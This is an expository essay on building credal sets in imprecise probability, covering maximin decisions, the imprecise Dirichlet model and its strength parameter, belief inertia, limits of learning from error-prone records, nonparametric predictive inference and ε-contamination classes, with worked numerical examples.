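# Building credal sets from data and from partial laws

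## What a credal set is and what its builder must decide

A credal set is a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions over the same outcomes. It represents the beliefs of an agent whose information does not single out one distribution. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members, and convex if it contains every weighted average, or mixture, of its members. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) credit the name to the philosopher Isaac Levi and the general theory of imprecise probability to the statistician Peter Walley.

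Statisticians, economists, engineers and philosophers all use credal sets, but they construct them in different ways. A statistician usually starts from data. Many distributions are compatible with a few observations, and the statistician uses some rule to turn the observations into a set. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a newer approach, infra-Bayesianism, for the theory of learning agents. It starts from a regularity that may hold in the world, and the set includes every distribution consistent with that regularity.

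### An urn and the maximin rule

Take an urn that holds 100 balls, each red or black. The agent knows that at most 25 are red and knows nothing else about the mix. With two colours, a single number p, the probability of drawing red, describes a whole distribution, and the agent's credal set is the interval of distributions with p between 0 and 0.25. (A real urn of 100 balls allows only p = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. Filling the gaps is harmless, as the argument about convexity below makes clear.)

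The lower expectation of a quantity is its smallest expected value over the distributions in the set, and the upper expectation is its largest. A ticket that pays 1 if the ball is red has expected value p, so its lower expectation is 0 and its upper expectation is 0.25. For a ticket on black, the lower and upper expectations are 0.75 and 1.

Once the mix is fixed, the draw has a definite probability, but the agent assigns no probabilities to the mix itself. Uncertainty of this second kind is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty by how an agent handles each. The agent takes a weighted average over ordinary uncertainty and evaluates Knightian uncertainty by its worst case. This differs from the more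 common division between uncertainty that further information could remove and uncertainty that it could not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the removable kind by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A dictionary would answer the question, but an agent without one can still assign probability one half to each answer, in which case the uncertainty is removable but not Knightian.

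Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the option whose lower expected utility is highest. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that wins 9 on red and loses 1 on black. Its expected value is 10p − 1, which runs from −1 to 1.5 over the set. Declining is worth 0 whatever the mix, so a maximin agent declines. An agent who spread belief evenly over the 26 possible mixes would work with p = 0.125, expect a gain of 0.25, and accept. In Filan's (2022) interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy likened maximin to imagining an adversary who selects the distribution from the set.

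One argument for maximin is that it can explain choices that no single distribution can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Under a single distribution, the first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires blue to be more probable than red. Maximin yields both preferences because the lower probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

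People do choose this way, but the philosopher Adam Elga has raised a doubt about whether they should. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin's bias. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails; another wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each bet alone has a lower expectation of −10, so an agent who judges them separately declines both and misses the certain gain of 5 from accepting both. The difficulty disappears if the agent applies maximin to whole plans, because the plan "accept both" has a lower expectation of 5.

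### Buying and selling prices

Lower and upper expectations can also be read as prices. If the agent values each unit of money equally, the lower expectation of a ticket is the most the agent will pay for it, and the upper expectation is the least the agent will accept for it. In the urn example, the agent will not pay anything for a ticket on red and will sell one for 0.25 or more. At prices between 0 and 0.25, the agent does not trade.

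Bruno de Finetti's betting argument for ordinary probability left no such gap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains, de Finetti took it that an agent who refuses to buy at some price must be happy to sell at that price. C.A.B. Smith questioned the assumption in 1961, and Walley worked out what remains without it. Three conditions on buying prices are enough:

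- The price of a ticket is at least its worst payout.
- Multiplying the payouts by a positive number multiplies the price by that number.
- The price of a bundle is at least the sum of the separate prices.

The last condition is an inequality because two tickets can be worth more together than the sum of their separate prices. In the urn example, the agent buys red at 0 and black at 0.75, a total of 0.75, but the pair is worth 1 because it pays 1 for certain. By the envelope theorem, buying prices meet the conditions exactly when they are the lower expectations of some set of distributions.

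Several sets can produce the same prices, but only one of them is closed and convex. Walley's *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (1999) also shows that prices for bets on single events may not be enough to recover it. Suppose an agent judges that a football team is at least as likely to fail to win as to win, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. These judgements put the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and of a loss between 0 and 1/3. A ticket that pays 1 on a win and costs 1 on a draw has a lower expectation of 0 under the original judgements, but −1/6 under the three intervals alone. This is because the intervals allow probabilities of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, which make a draw more probable than a win. A builder who reports only intervals may therefore lose information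 when there are three or more outcomes, though not when there are two.

### Why convexity costs nothing

The agent with the urn may object that a mixture of two admissible distributions is a third distribution, and that nobody argued for including it. Under maximin the addition changes no decision. For distributions P and Q, a weight λ between 0 and 1, and a payoff f, the expected value of f under the mixture λP + (1 − λ)Q is

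λ E_P[f] + (1 − λ) E_Q[f].

This is an average of two numbers, so it cannot be lower than the smaller one. Similarly, if a sequence of distributions converges to P, the expected values of f converge to its expected value under P (given finitely many outcomes, or a bounded continuous f), so any lower bound that holds for the whole sequence also holds for P. The worst expected value over a set therefore equals the worst over its closed convex hull, the smallest closed convex set that contains it. For the urn, the 26 possible mixes, the full interval from 0 to 0.25, and the two endpoints alone all give every bet the same lower expectation.

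The argument depends on the decision rule. Levi favoured a rule that permits any option that is best under at least one member of the set. Suppose the probability of an event is either 0.1 or 0.9, and the options are a unit bet on the event, a unit bet against it, and a sure 0.6. The sure 0.6 is best under neither distribution, but it is best under their even mixture, so convexity changes what Levi's rule permits. Walley adds that convexity can also matter when the agent combines the set with other sets.

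Mixing can also destroy independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two distributions. Events X and Y are independent under both, and each event has probability 1/3 under the first and 2/3 under the second. An equal mixture of the two distributions gives each event probability 1/2, so independence would require the probability of both occurring to be 1/4, but it is 5/18. A builder who wants two events to be independent under every distribution in the set cannot also require the set to be convex.

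### Single draws and sequences

The chance of an outcome is the unknown probability with which a source produces it. If someone returns each ball to the urn before the next draw, the chance of red is the fraction of red balls. Observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when all have the same distribution and none alters the probabilities of the others. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that this is a common assumption about training data in machine learning. A sequence is exchangeable when its probability does not depend on the order of its outcomes.

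Exchangeable sequences include every i.i.d. sequence and some that are not i.i.d. For example, suppose an agent picks at random between a coin with chance 1/3 of heads and a coin with chance 2/3, then tosses the chosen coin twice. Heads then tails has the same probability as tails then heads, 2/9, so the tosses are exchangeable. They are not independent, because a head on the first toss is evidence for the coin that favours heads, and it raises the probability of a second head from 1/2 to 5/9. An agent who does not know a chance learns about it through this dependence.

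A one-step set is a credal set for the next observation, and a sequence set is a credal set for the whole sequence. The same one-step set can belong to different sequence sets. Consider a ticket that pays 1 if the first ball is red and costs 1 if the second is red. If the mix of balls never changes, both draws have the same probability p of being red, so the ticket's expected value is p − p = 0 under every distribution and the agent can price it exactly. If somebody may refill the urn before each draw, always with at most 25 red balls, the set for any single draw is still 0 to 0.25, but the ticket's expected value ranges from −0.25 to 0.25. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies a setting similar to the refilled urn. Each action has a fixed credal set, which the agent does not know, and in every round an adversary picks any distribution from the chosen action's set.

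Walley gives a case in which the one-step sets contain no imprecision. Someone tosses a coin twice. The probability of heads is exactly 1/2 on each toss, but the agent knows nothing about how one toss affects the other, so the probability of two heads could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2.

### Two reasons for using a set

A builder may want a set because the evidence has not yet fixed a chance. After a hundred tosses of a coin they know is fair, two people will agree that the probability of heads is 1/2. They might also assign 1/2 to a coin that nobody has tossed, by symmetry, but no evidence supports that number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy represents the known coin by the single value 0.5 and the untested one by the whole interval from 0 to 1. Defenders of single distributions reply that the difference already shows in how far new tosses would move each probability. They are right,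 but this gives the agent no reason to prefer a bet on the known coin. When the only problem is too little data, the set's width represents the missing data and should shrink as data arrive. Methods for this case include Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, which turns counts into probability intervals; contamination classes, which surround a best guess with distributions that partly depart from it; and confidence regions.

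In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) considers a sequence of bits in which every odd-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and nothing constrains the even-numbered bits. The corresponding set, which Kosoy calls an incomplete model, contains every distribution over sequences that gives this regularity probability one. We can call the regularity a "partial law" and whatever it leaves unconstrained the "free part". The law itself will never narrow the free part, however many bits the agent sees, so Kosoy's reason for using a set has little to do with a shortage of data.

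The motive is non-realizability, the problem that the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses. Bayesian forecasts have strong guarantees when it is. But Kosoy points out that a forecaster needs more computation than any hypothesis it uses. The guarantees therefore cover only environments simpler than the forecaster, which excludes any world that contains the forecaster or others like it. Kosoy told Filan (2021) that Bayesian agents have in effect a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity. A world too complex to match any hypothesis may still have simple properties, and an agent can hold a hypothesis about those properties alone.

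Filan asked why the agent shouldn't average over the free part instead. Kosoy answered that a wrong guess there can spoil what the agent learns about the regular part. A small calculation confirms this. Suppose the even bits are always 0 and the odd bits are always 1. Hypothesis A says that even bits are always 0 and odd bits are fair coin tosses. Hypothesis B gives probability 0.6 to a 0 on even bits and 0.9 to a 1 on odd bits. Each pair of bits has probability 0.5 under A and 0.54 under B, so after 100 pairs the evidence favours B by about 2,200 to one, and the forecaster ends up giving probability 0.6 to a 0 on even bits, although it always occurs. If both hypotheses had given the odd bits the same probabilities, those bits would not have affected the comparison. With a partial law the agent makes no guess about the odd bits. If the true distribution is in the set, a plan's true expected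 utility is at least its lower expected utility.

### What the builder must decide

The same set can come from either motive. In one of Kosoy's incomplete models, each observation has three possible values, and each value must have probability at least 0.1. The model fits any process seen through a sensor that reports a uniformly random value with probability 0.3. For one observation, it is also the contamination class that puts weight 0.3 on the uniform distribution and 0.7 on any distribution. So the builder must decide several things that the shape of a set doesn't determine.

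The builder must decide which distributions belong in the set. In the urn example, a distribution belongs if it fits the known limit on the number of red balls. In other cases, the criterion may be agreement with data, closeness to an estimate, or consistency with a law.

The size of the credal set for the urn came from a count of 25, but a statistician often has to set the size by choosing a number that no observation supplies, such as a confidence level. Under a partial law, the size depends on how much the law leaves unspecified.

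When new data arrive, the usual method conditions every member of the set on them, and it can fail badly. Suppose the mix of balls is fixed and a thousand draws with replacement all come out black. The distribution on which exactly 25 balls are red gave that run a tiny but nonzero probability, so it stays in the set and the upper probability of red stays at 0.25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this problem as belief inertia. Conditioning can even widen an interval. In Walley's example of a pair of fair tosses, an agent who sees the first toss land heads must move from a probability of exactly 1/2 for heads on the second to the whole interval from 0 to 1.

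Observations can show some credal sets to be wrong. If 400 of a thousand draws from the urn came out red, the count would be about eleven standard deviations above 250, the highest expected count the set allows, and the agent should stop believing in the limit. A single mismatched pair refutes the law of repeated bits. No observation can refute the set of all distributions, but its lower expectation for any bet is the bet's worst payout, so an agent using it would never choose a bet that could lose money when it could decline.

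## Building a set from counts: the imprecise Dirichlet model

The imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM) turns a record of past observations into a credal set for the next one. Walley (1996) proposed it for problems where the agent starts with no information about a source, perhaps not even a list of its possible outcomes. His example is a closed bag of coloured marbles. Before the first draw, red has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. The interval narrows as the agent draws marbles, notes their colours and puts them back.

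### From one prior to a set of priors

Suppose the bag holds K colours with unknown chances θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_K, which add up to 1. The agent makes N draws and counts n₁ marbles of the first colour, n₂ of the second, and so on. If the chances stay the same throughout, the probability of the observed sequence is

θ₁^n₁ × θ₂^n₂ × … × θ_K^n_K.

This is the multinomial likelihood when treated as a function of the unknown chances. It depends only on the counts, not on the order of the draws.

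A Bayesian also needs a prior, which here is a distribution over the chances themselves. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

θ₁^(st₁ − 1) × θ₂^(st₂ − 1) × … × θ_K^(st_K − 1).

The numbers t₁, …, t_K are positive and add up to 1. Each is the prior mean of the corresponding chance, and so the probability the agent gives that colour on the first draw. The positive number s is the strength of the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which adds each count to the matching exponent. The result is another Dirichlet distribution, now with strength N + s. For a colour with count n and prior mean t, the probability that the next marble has that colour is

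(n + st)/(N + s).

This is an average of the observed frequency n/N, with weight N, and the prior mean t, with weight s. The prior has the same effect as s extra draws, a share t of which had the colour in question.

An ordinary Bayesian has to choose both s and t. In the IDM, the agent chooses only s and uses every possible t. The probability approaches its smallest value as t approaches 0 and its largest as t approaches 1, so the interval for the next draw runs

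from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s).

The lower end is the colour's frequency if all s extra draws are other colours, and the upper end is its frequency if they are all that colour. The interval's width is s/(N + s), which is 1 before any data and 1/2 after s draws. The observed frequency always lies inside the interval.

The set of priors is not convex, but its closed convex hull is a credal set with the same lower expectations. For the next draw, the model gives a contamination class, in which each member mixes the observed frequencies with an arbitrary distribution that gets weight s/(N + s). The agent can then compute a bet's lower expectation by adding up what the bet would have paid on the N recorded draws, adding s times its worst payout, and dividing by N + s.

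### The bag of marbles

Walley's six draws are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With s = 2, the probability of red on the next draw ranges from 1/8 to 3/8 (0.125 to 0.375). With s = 1, it ranges from 1/7 to 2/7 (0.143 to 0.286).

The choice of s can change a decision. Suppose a bet wins 1 if the next marble is not red and loses 2 if it is. Over the six recorded draws, it would have won 1 five times and lost 2 once, for a total gain of 3. With s = 1, its lower expectation is (3 − 2)/7, or about 0.14, so a maximin agent accepts. With s = 2, it is (3 − 4)/8, or −0.125, so the agent declines.

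The interval does not depend on K, the number of colours. If the agent looks again at the blue marbles and sorts them into navy and sky blue, the count for red is still 1 and the total is still 6, so the interval for red is the same. The interval for "red or blue" is also the same whether the agent keeps one tally for the two colours or two. The count is 4 either way, so with s = 2 the interval runs from 4/8 to 6/8. The intervals stay the same because merging two colours in a Dirichlet distribution adds their prior means and leaves s unchanged. Since the set contains every t before the merger, it contains every t after it.

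No single symmetric prior has this property. The uniform prior, which treats every possible set of chances as equally likely, corresponds to one extra draw of each colour. Lee, in *Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, applies it to the same six draws and gets a probability of red of 0.2 if the agent lists four colours, 0.25 if the list is "red" and "other", and 0.333 if the list is two shades of red and "other". Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, notes that refining the list can bring the answer as close to 0 or 1 as one likes. Walley took this as a reason to give up single priors, because someone facing an unknown bag has no correct list to start from.

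### Choosing the strength

The data do not determine s. Walley suggested values such as 1 or 2, and most later arguments concern which other methods' results the intervals should contain.

Bernard's case for s of at least 1 uses an example with eight successes and two failures in ten trials, and tests whether the chance of success is greater than 1/2. A conventional test computes a p-value, the probability of a result this extreme if the chance were exactly 1/2. The p-value depends on whether the experimenter planned to stop after ten trials, after eight successes or after two failures, and on whether results exactly as extreme as the observed one count. Across these choices it ranges from 11/1024 to 56/1024, or about 0.011 to 0.055, a range that includes the customary threshold of 0.05. With s = 1, the IDM's interval for the probability that the chance is at most 1/2 has the same endpoints.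 This interval covers the p-values from every version of the test, and the agent does not need to know the experimenter's plans. A smaller s would exclude some of those p-values.

The case for s = 2 comes from problems with many categories. Suppose each marble carries a number, and the agent knows the smallest and largest possible numbers and wants to estimate the average over the whole bag. One natural prior treats every average between those two as equally likely. Bernard shows that the IDM covers this prior only if s is at least 2.

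Another way to choose s is to decide how fast the interval should narrow. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) describes the common choice of halving the imprecision after the first observation, which gives s = 1 in the IDM. In the paper's related model for comparing two samples, an observation is a pair with one draw from each, and the same requirement gives s = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The value of s that the rule gives therefore depends on the model.

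Some critics find s = 1 and s = 2 too small. After a single draw from an unknown bag, the lower probability that the second marble matches the first is 1/(1 + s), which is 1/2 or 1/3, a lot of confidence to take from one marble. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, raise a similar complaint about equipment with four redundant components. Of 36 recorded failures, 35 involved a single component and one involved two. The analyst initially judges that at most 0.5% of failures will involve all four. With s = 2, the upper probability of such a failure falls to 0.01/38, which is less than 0.03%. Troffaes and colleagues consider this drop far too fast, since nobody would expect to see such an event in 36 failures anyway.

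Their model differs from Walley's because the analyst limits t from the start. With every t allowed, the upper probability after the same data would be 2/38, or about 5%, which is ten times the analyst's initial limit. The example shows the risk of combining a small s with a narrow range of t, but it is only a weak objection to the plain IDM. It also led them to a practical way of choosing s, which is to ask how many single-component failures the analyst would have to see before halving the upper probability of a multiple failure. An engineer can answer that question, and the answer is the value of s. In the example they use s = 10 for this purpose and s = 1 for how quickly surprising data should lower a probability. With s ranging from 1 to 10, the upper probability of a four-component failure is about 0.11%.

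Because the interval for a smaller s lies inside the interval for a larger one, an analyst can report results for two values and let readers see whether the choice matters. It can matter even in large samples, because the width s/(N + s) applies only to the next draw, and the intervals for other questions can stay wide. Bernard considers 100 draws with no reds. With s = 1, the probability that the next marble is red is at most 1/101. Yet the probability that the chance of red exceeds one in a thousand could be anything from 0 to 0.905, because 100 draws are too few to distinguish a chance of zero from a chance of one in a thousand.

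### Why the strength has to be fixed

If an agent who knows nothing about the bag admits every value of s along with every value of t, the agent will never learn anything. However large N is, the lower end n/(N + s) approaches 0 as s grows and the upper end (n + s)/(N + s) approaches 1.

Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. With s = 2, the probability of heads on the next toss ranges from 500/1002 to 502/1002, or about 0.499 to 0.501. If the set instead allows priors of any strength, it includes one with mean 0.95 and strength 8,000, which gives heads a probability of (500 + 7,600)/9,000, or 0.9. Stronger priors with higher means give 0.99 or 0.999, and priors with low means do the same for tails. If the tosses went on like this, the probability from each prior would approach 1/2, but the range across the set would not narrow, because the set always contains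 priors too strong for the data so far to outweigh.

This is the same belief inertia as in the urn with at most 25 red balls. The philosopher James Joyce accepts it for a coin about which the agent has no information, because he thinks such an agent also does not know how frequencies should change its opinions and so has no basis for learning. Vallinder replies in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem extends far beyond coins. If a set must include every prior that the evidence has not ruled out, the agent's initial probability for any contingent claim covers the whole range between 0 and 1. It stays that way until the evidence settles the claim or fixes its chance, and Vallinder argues that agents can rarely establish a chance without first narrowing some other belief.

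Joyce mentions, without endorsing, a repair that excludes extreme priors. Every prior must give some probability to each range of possible biases, and its mean must lie within limits such as 0.1 and 0.9. Vallinder proves that this doesn't work. For any record of tosses and any number between the limits, some prior that meets both conditions gives heads exactly that probability on the next toss. For example, after 500 heads in a thousand tosses, a prior with mean 0.85 and strength 6,000 gives heads a probability of 0.8. The inertia comes from the prior's strength, which the repair doesn't limit.

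Limiting the ratio of the prior's parameters, as Vallinder suggests in passing, also fails to restore learning, for the same reason. For a coin, the Dirichlet prior has two parameters, α = st for heads and β = s(1 − t) for tails. Keeping each at most m times the other, for some fixed m, restricts only the mean, to between 1/(m + 1) and m/(m + 1), so the theorem still applies. An upper limit on the strength s = α + β does restore learning, and the IDM has such a limit built in.

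Fixing s excludes some priors without any evidence against them. For example, nothing the agent knows about an untested coin rules out a prior of strength 8,000. Joyce's reason for using sets was that adopting a single distribution means claiming more than the evidence supports, and the same objection can be made against adopting a set with s = 2.

The reply is that any agent who learns from frequencies must go beyond the evidence somewhere. Walley proved that an agent who starts with no restrictions on its beliefs ends with none, whatever the data. Vallinder accepts that every way out of belief inertia goes beyond the evidence, and suggests that the advantage of a set may be that it goes less far. An ordinary Bayesian chooses s and all the prior means, while an agent using the IDM chooses only s. This seems enough to defend the model as a statistical method, since s is a single number that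 anyone can inspect and change. But it does not justify the idea that a credal set contains all and only the distributions the evidence allows, because s determines how fast the agent learns, and the agent chooses s without deriving it from the evidence.

### When the record may contain errors

So far the agent has recorded every colour correctly. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, asked what happens when it sometimes makes mistakes. In their setup, each draw has a true colour, which the agent does not see, and a recorded colour. For each pair of colours, the agent knows the probability of recording the one when the true colour is the other. Every colour on the recording list can arise from at least one true colour. The agent uses the IDM's priors for the chances of the true colours and wants the probability that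 the next true colour is, say, red. Their theorem has three parts:

- If every true colour can produce every recorded colour, the interval for red runs from 0 to 1, whatever the record contains and however long it is.
- The upper probability of red falls below 1 exactly when the record contains some colour that a red marble could never produce.
- The lower probability of red rises above 0 exactly when the record contains some colour that only a red marble could produce.

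The size of the error probabilities makes no difference as long as they are above zero. Suppose there are two colours, red and black, with s = 2, and the agent has recorded two reds. If recording is perfect, the probability of red on the next draw ranges from 2/4 to 4/4. If the agent records the wrong colour 1% of the time, the range is 0 to 1.

Computing the answer for single priors from the set shows where the collapse comes from:

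| Prior mean for red | Probability of red, perfect recording | Probability of red, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.747 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.482 |
| 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.124 |
| 0.000001 | 0.500 | 0.002 |

A 1% error rate hardly matters for moderate priors. But an agent who starts out almost certain that the bag contains no red marbles will explain two recorded reds as two mistakes, because the probability of two mistakes in a row is 0.0001 and the agent's prior mean for red may be only 0.000001. More data do not help, because the set of priors always contains a more extreme one. After twenty recorded reds, an agent whose prior mean for red is below roughly 10⁻³⁸ will still explain them all as mistakes. If recording were perfect, one red marble would prove that the bag contains red.

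Piatti and colleagues also rule out some ways around the problem. If the agent is unsure of the error rate and puts a continuous distribution over it, the interval still runs from 0 to 1. Applying the IDM to the recorded colours and correcting for errors afterwards also fails, because it can produce negative probabilities. If ten draws are all recorded as black and the error rate is 20%, this method with s = 2 gives red an upper probability of about −0.06.

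Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, extend the result to other sets of priors that give each outcome an initial interval from 0 to 1. If the likelihood is continuous and greater than zero for every possible value of the chances, each interval remains 0 to 1 whatever the data. The plain IDM avoids this problem because its likelihood can be zero. For example, seeing a red marble rules out a zero chance of red. Their example is a medical test that can give both false negatives and false positives. An agent who starts from such a set of priors can test any number of people and learn nothing about how common the illness is. If the test had no false positives, one positive result would raise the lower probability that the next person is ill above 0, but the upper probability would stay at 1.

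Real records nearly always contain some errors, so this is a serious result for anyone who wants to begin in complete ignorance. In practice, it is simple to avoid by setting a minimum prior mean. In the example with two recorded reds and 1% errors, a minimum of 0.01 for red gives a lower probability of 0.48, close to the 0.5 of perfect recording. However, red then no longer starts with a lower probability of 0. Piatti and colleagues regard this as giving up prior ignorance, and they recommend research on models that start from slightly stronger beliefs. That seems right, since hardly anybody would defend the priors that cause the collapse.

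### What the draws must be like

The IDM does not require a complete list of colours in advance, but the agent must be able to tell whether each marble belongs to the category in question. The model also treats the draws as exchangeable. For an unlimited sequence, this is equivalent to treating them as independent draws with one fixed set of chances. Bernard points out that exchangeability alone is enough for predictions, including joint predictions about several future draws, so an agent can use the model without believing in chances.

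The interval does not show whether these assumptions hold. Suppose a hundred draws alternate perfectly between red and black, starting with red. With s = 2, the probability of red on the next draw runs from 50/102 to 52/102, but anyone who has noticed the pattern will expect red. Swapping the bag after the hundredth draw would not widen the interval either, because its width depends only on s and the number of draws.

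In *Learning from multinomial data*, Coolen and Augustin (2005) developed an alternative called nonparametric predictive inference. It also relies on exchangeability and correct recording, but needs neither a prior nor a value for s. It represents the source as a wheel with a spinning arrow. Each colour occupies one unbroken segment of the wheel, of unknown size. Past observations are lines on the wheel, with lines of the same colour next to each other. The lines cut the wheel into slices, and the next observation is equally likely to fall in any slice.

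Walley's six draws give six slices, each with probability 1/6. Two slices lie between blue lines and must be blue, and one lies between the green lines and must be green. The other three lie between lines of different colours and could belong to either neighbour or to a new colour. Red has only one line, so no slice has to be red, but the two beside it might be. The probability of red therefore runs from 0 to 2/6, and the probability of blue from 2/6 to 4/6. Seeing a colour only once never makes its lower probability positive, which avoids the complaint about the second marble.

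The two methods also treat unseen colours differently. On the wheel, the probability of a new colour is at most 3/6. It would be at most 1/6 if all six marbles had been blue, and could be as high as 1 if all six had been different. In the IDM with s = 2, the upper probability is 2/8 in all three cases, although drawing six different colours surely makes a seventh colour more likely.

Coolen and Augustin's intervals depend on how the agent sorts the data. Suppose four draws produce one red, one yellow, one blue and one white marble. The probability that the next marble is red or yellow runs from 0 to 1 if the agent records four separate colours, but from 1/4 to 3/4 if the agent records red and yellow as a single category. The IDM with s = 2 gives 1/3 to 2/3 either way. Coolen and Augustin accept this dependence, arguing that a more detailed record needs more data to support equally precise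 conclusions. Their method also needs the assumption that each colour occupies one unbroken segment, since without it every interval would run from 0 to 1. It only predicts future observations, whereas the IDM also describes beliefs about the chances and can include prior information by restricting t.

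## Building a set by allowing for contamination of a best estimate

An agent often has a best estimate of a distribution already, from data, a model or an expert, without fully trusting it. A contamination class keeps the estimate but gives it less than full weight. For a best estimate P and a number ε between 0 and 1, the class contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where Q can be any distribution over the same outcomes.

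Suppose an event A is neither impossible nor certain. Q can give it any probability from 0 to 1, so the probability of A runs

from (1 − ε)P(A) to (1 − ε)P(A) + ε.

Impossible events keep probability 0 and certain events keep probability 1. The lower expectation of a payoff is (1 − ε) times its expected value under P, plus ε times its worst value.

Suppose a traveller thinks a bus will be on time with probability 0.6, late with probability 0.38 and cancelled with probability 0.02. With ε = 0.1, the probability intervals are 0.54 to 0.64, 0.342 to 0.442, and 0.018 to 0.118. Each is 0.1 wide, but this matters most for cancellation, whose upper probability is nearly six times the best estimate. If the bus is worth 10 when on time, 5 when late and −50 when cancelled, its expected value under the best estimate is 6.9, but its lower expectation is 0.9 × 6.9 − 0.1 × 50, or 1.21. A maximin traveller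 would therefore prefer a taxi worth 4. With ε = 0.05, the lower expectation of the bus rises to 4.06, so the same traveller would take the bus.

A distribution R belongs to the class exactly when it gives each outcome at least 1 − ε times its probability under P. The leftover probability then adds up to ε, and Q can account for it however it is spread. The smallest ε that admits R is therefore 1 minus the smallest ratio R(x)/P(x) over the outcomes x. Data can show that a chosen ε is too small for a given best estimate, but not that it is too large, since raising ε only adds distributions.

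### The link with the imprecise Dirichlet model

The IDM's set for the next draw is the contamination class around the observed frequencies, with ε = s/(N + s) and the prior means in place of Q. Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov use this relation in *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021) to set ε from the size of a training set. For Walley's six marbles with s = 2, ε is 1/4, and the contamination bounds give red the same interval as before, 1/8 to 3/8.

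In the IDM, ε falls as data arrive. With s = 2, it is 0.02 after 98 draws and 0.002 after 998. The definition of a contamination class doesn't specify how ε should change with data. A builder who fixes ε at 1/4 and updates only the frequencies will still have intervals 0.25 wide after a million draws. This may or may not be a mistake, depending on what ε represents.

### Corrupt data and doubtful opinions

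In robust statistics, a field that John Tukey and Peter Huber helped to found, P is the distribution of good observations and ε is the share of corrupt ones. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, lists misplaced decimal points, copying errors and measurements of the wrong population among the causes of corruption. Even a small ε can make an estimate much worse. In a calculation by Tukey, 10% of observations come from a normal distribution with three times the usual spread, and the efficiency of the ordinary average falls to about 70%. It then needs roughly 1.4 times as many observations as the best estimator to reach the same precision. An average that drops the highest and lowest 6% of observations keeps an efficiency above about 95%.

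The agent usually wants to know about the good observations, not the next record. Suppose 40% of a very large file of medical records list the patient as a smoker, and up to 10% of the records are corrupt. If 10% are corrupt and all of those list the patient as a smoker, the share of smokers among good records is 0.3/0.9, or 33%. If none of them do, it is 0.4/0.9, or 44%. More records from the same clinic would not narrow this range, because they may be corrupt at the same rate.

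In Bayesian statistics, the agent more often contaminates the prior. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, start from a prior elicited from an expert and let ε express how much error in it they consider possible. Nobody can measure this ε by checking a sample of records. But the data are sound, so the agent can hope that enough of them will make doubt about the prior unimportant.

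### What a contaminated prior implies after data

Let A be a region of possible values for an unknown parameter, such as the chance of red. B is the posterior probability of A under the base prior, m is the average likelihood of the data under that prior, and M is the largest likelihood of any value outside A. The agent applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the class and looks for the smallest posterior probability of A.

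Any contamination placed inside A adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule, which raises the fraction. The worst contamination therefore lies outside A and adds only to the denominator. It adds most when it sits entirely on the value with likelihood M. This gives

lower posterior probability of A = B/(1 + kM/m), where k = ε/(1 − ε).

The upper posterior probability of A is 1 minus the lower posterior probability of everything outside A. In *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, Walley (2002) uses equivalent formulas and credits Huber with an early version.

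Walley applies the formulas to the bag with one red marble in six draws. Under a uniform base prior, the posterior probability that the chance of red is at least 1/2 is 0.0625. With ε = 0.1, this probability ranges from 0.048 to 0.126, so the agent can still be fairly confident that red is in the minority.

Data that conflict with the base prior widen the range of posterior probabilities. Suppose an agent measures an unknown quantity once, with normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, and starts from a normal base prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With ε = 0.1, the initial probability that the quantity is positive runs from 0.45 to 0.55. A measurement of exactly 0 changes this range to 0.43 to 0.57. If the measurement is 4 instead, the base prior gives a probability of 0.5 that the quantity exceeds 2, but the probabilities across the class run from 0.23 to 0.95. Pericchi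 (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, identifies this widening as a feature of classes built around a base prior. The feature seems useful, since an agent should trust a prior less after it fits the data badly. The IDM lacks this feature, because the width of its interval for the next draw doesn't depend on the outcomes of earlier draws.

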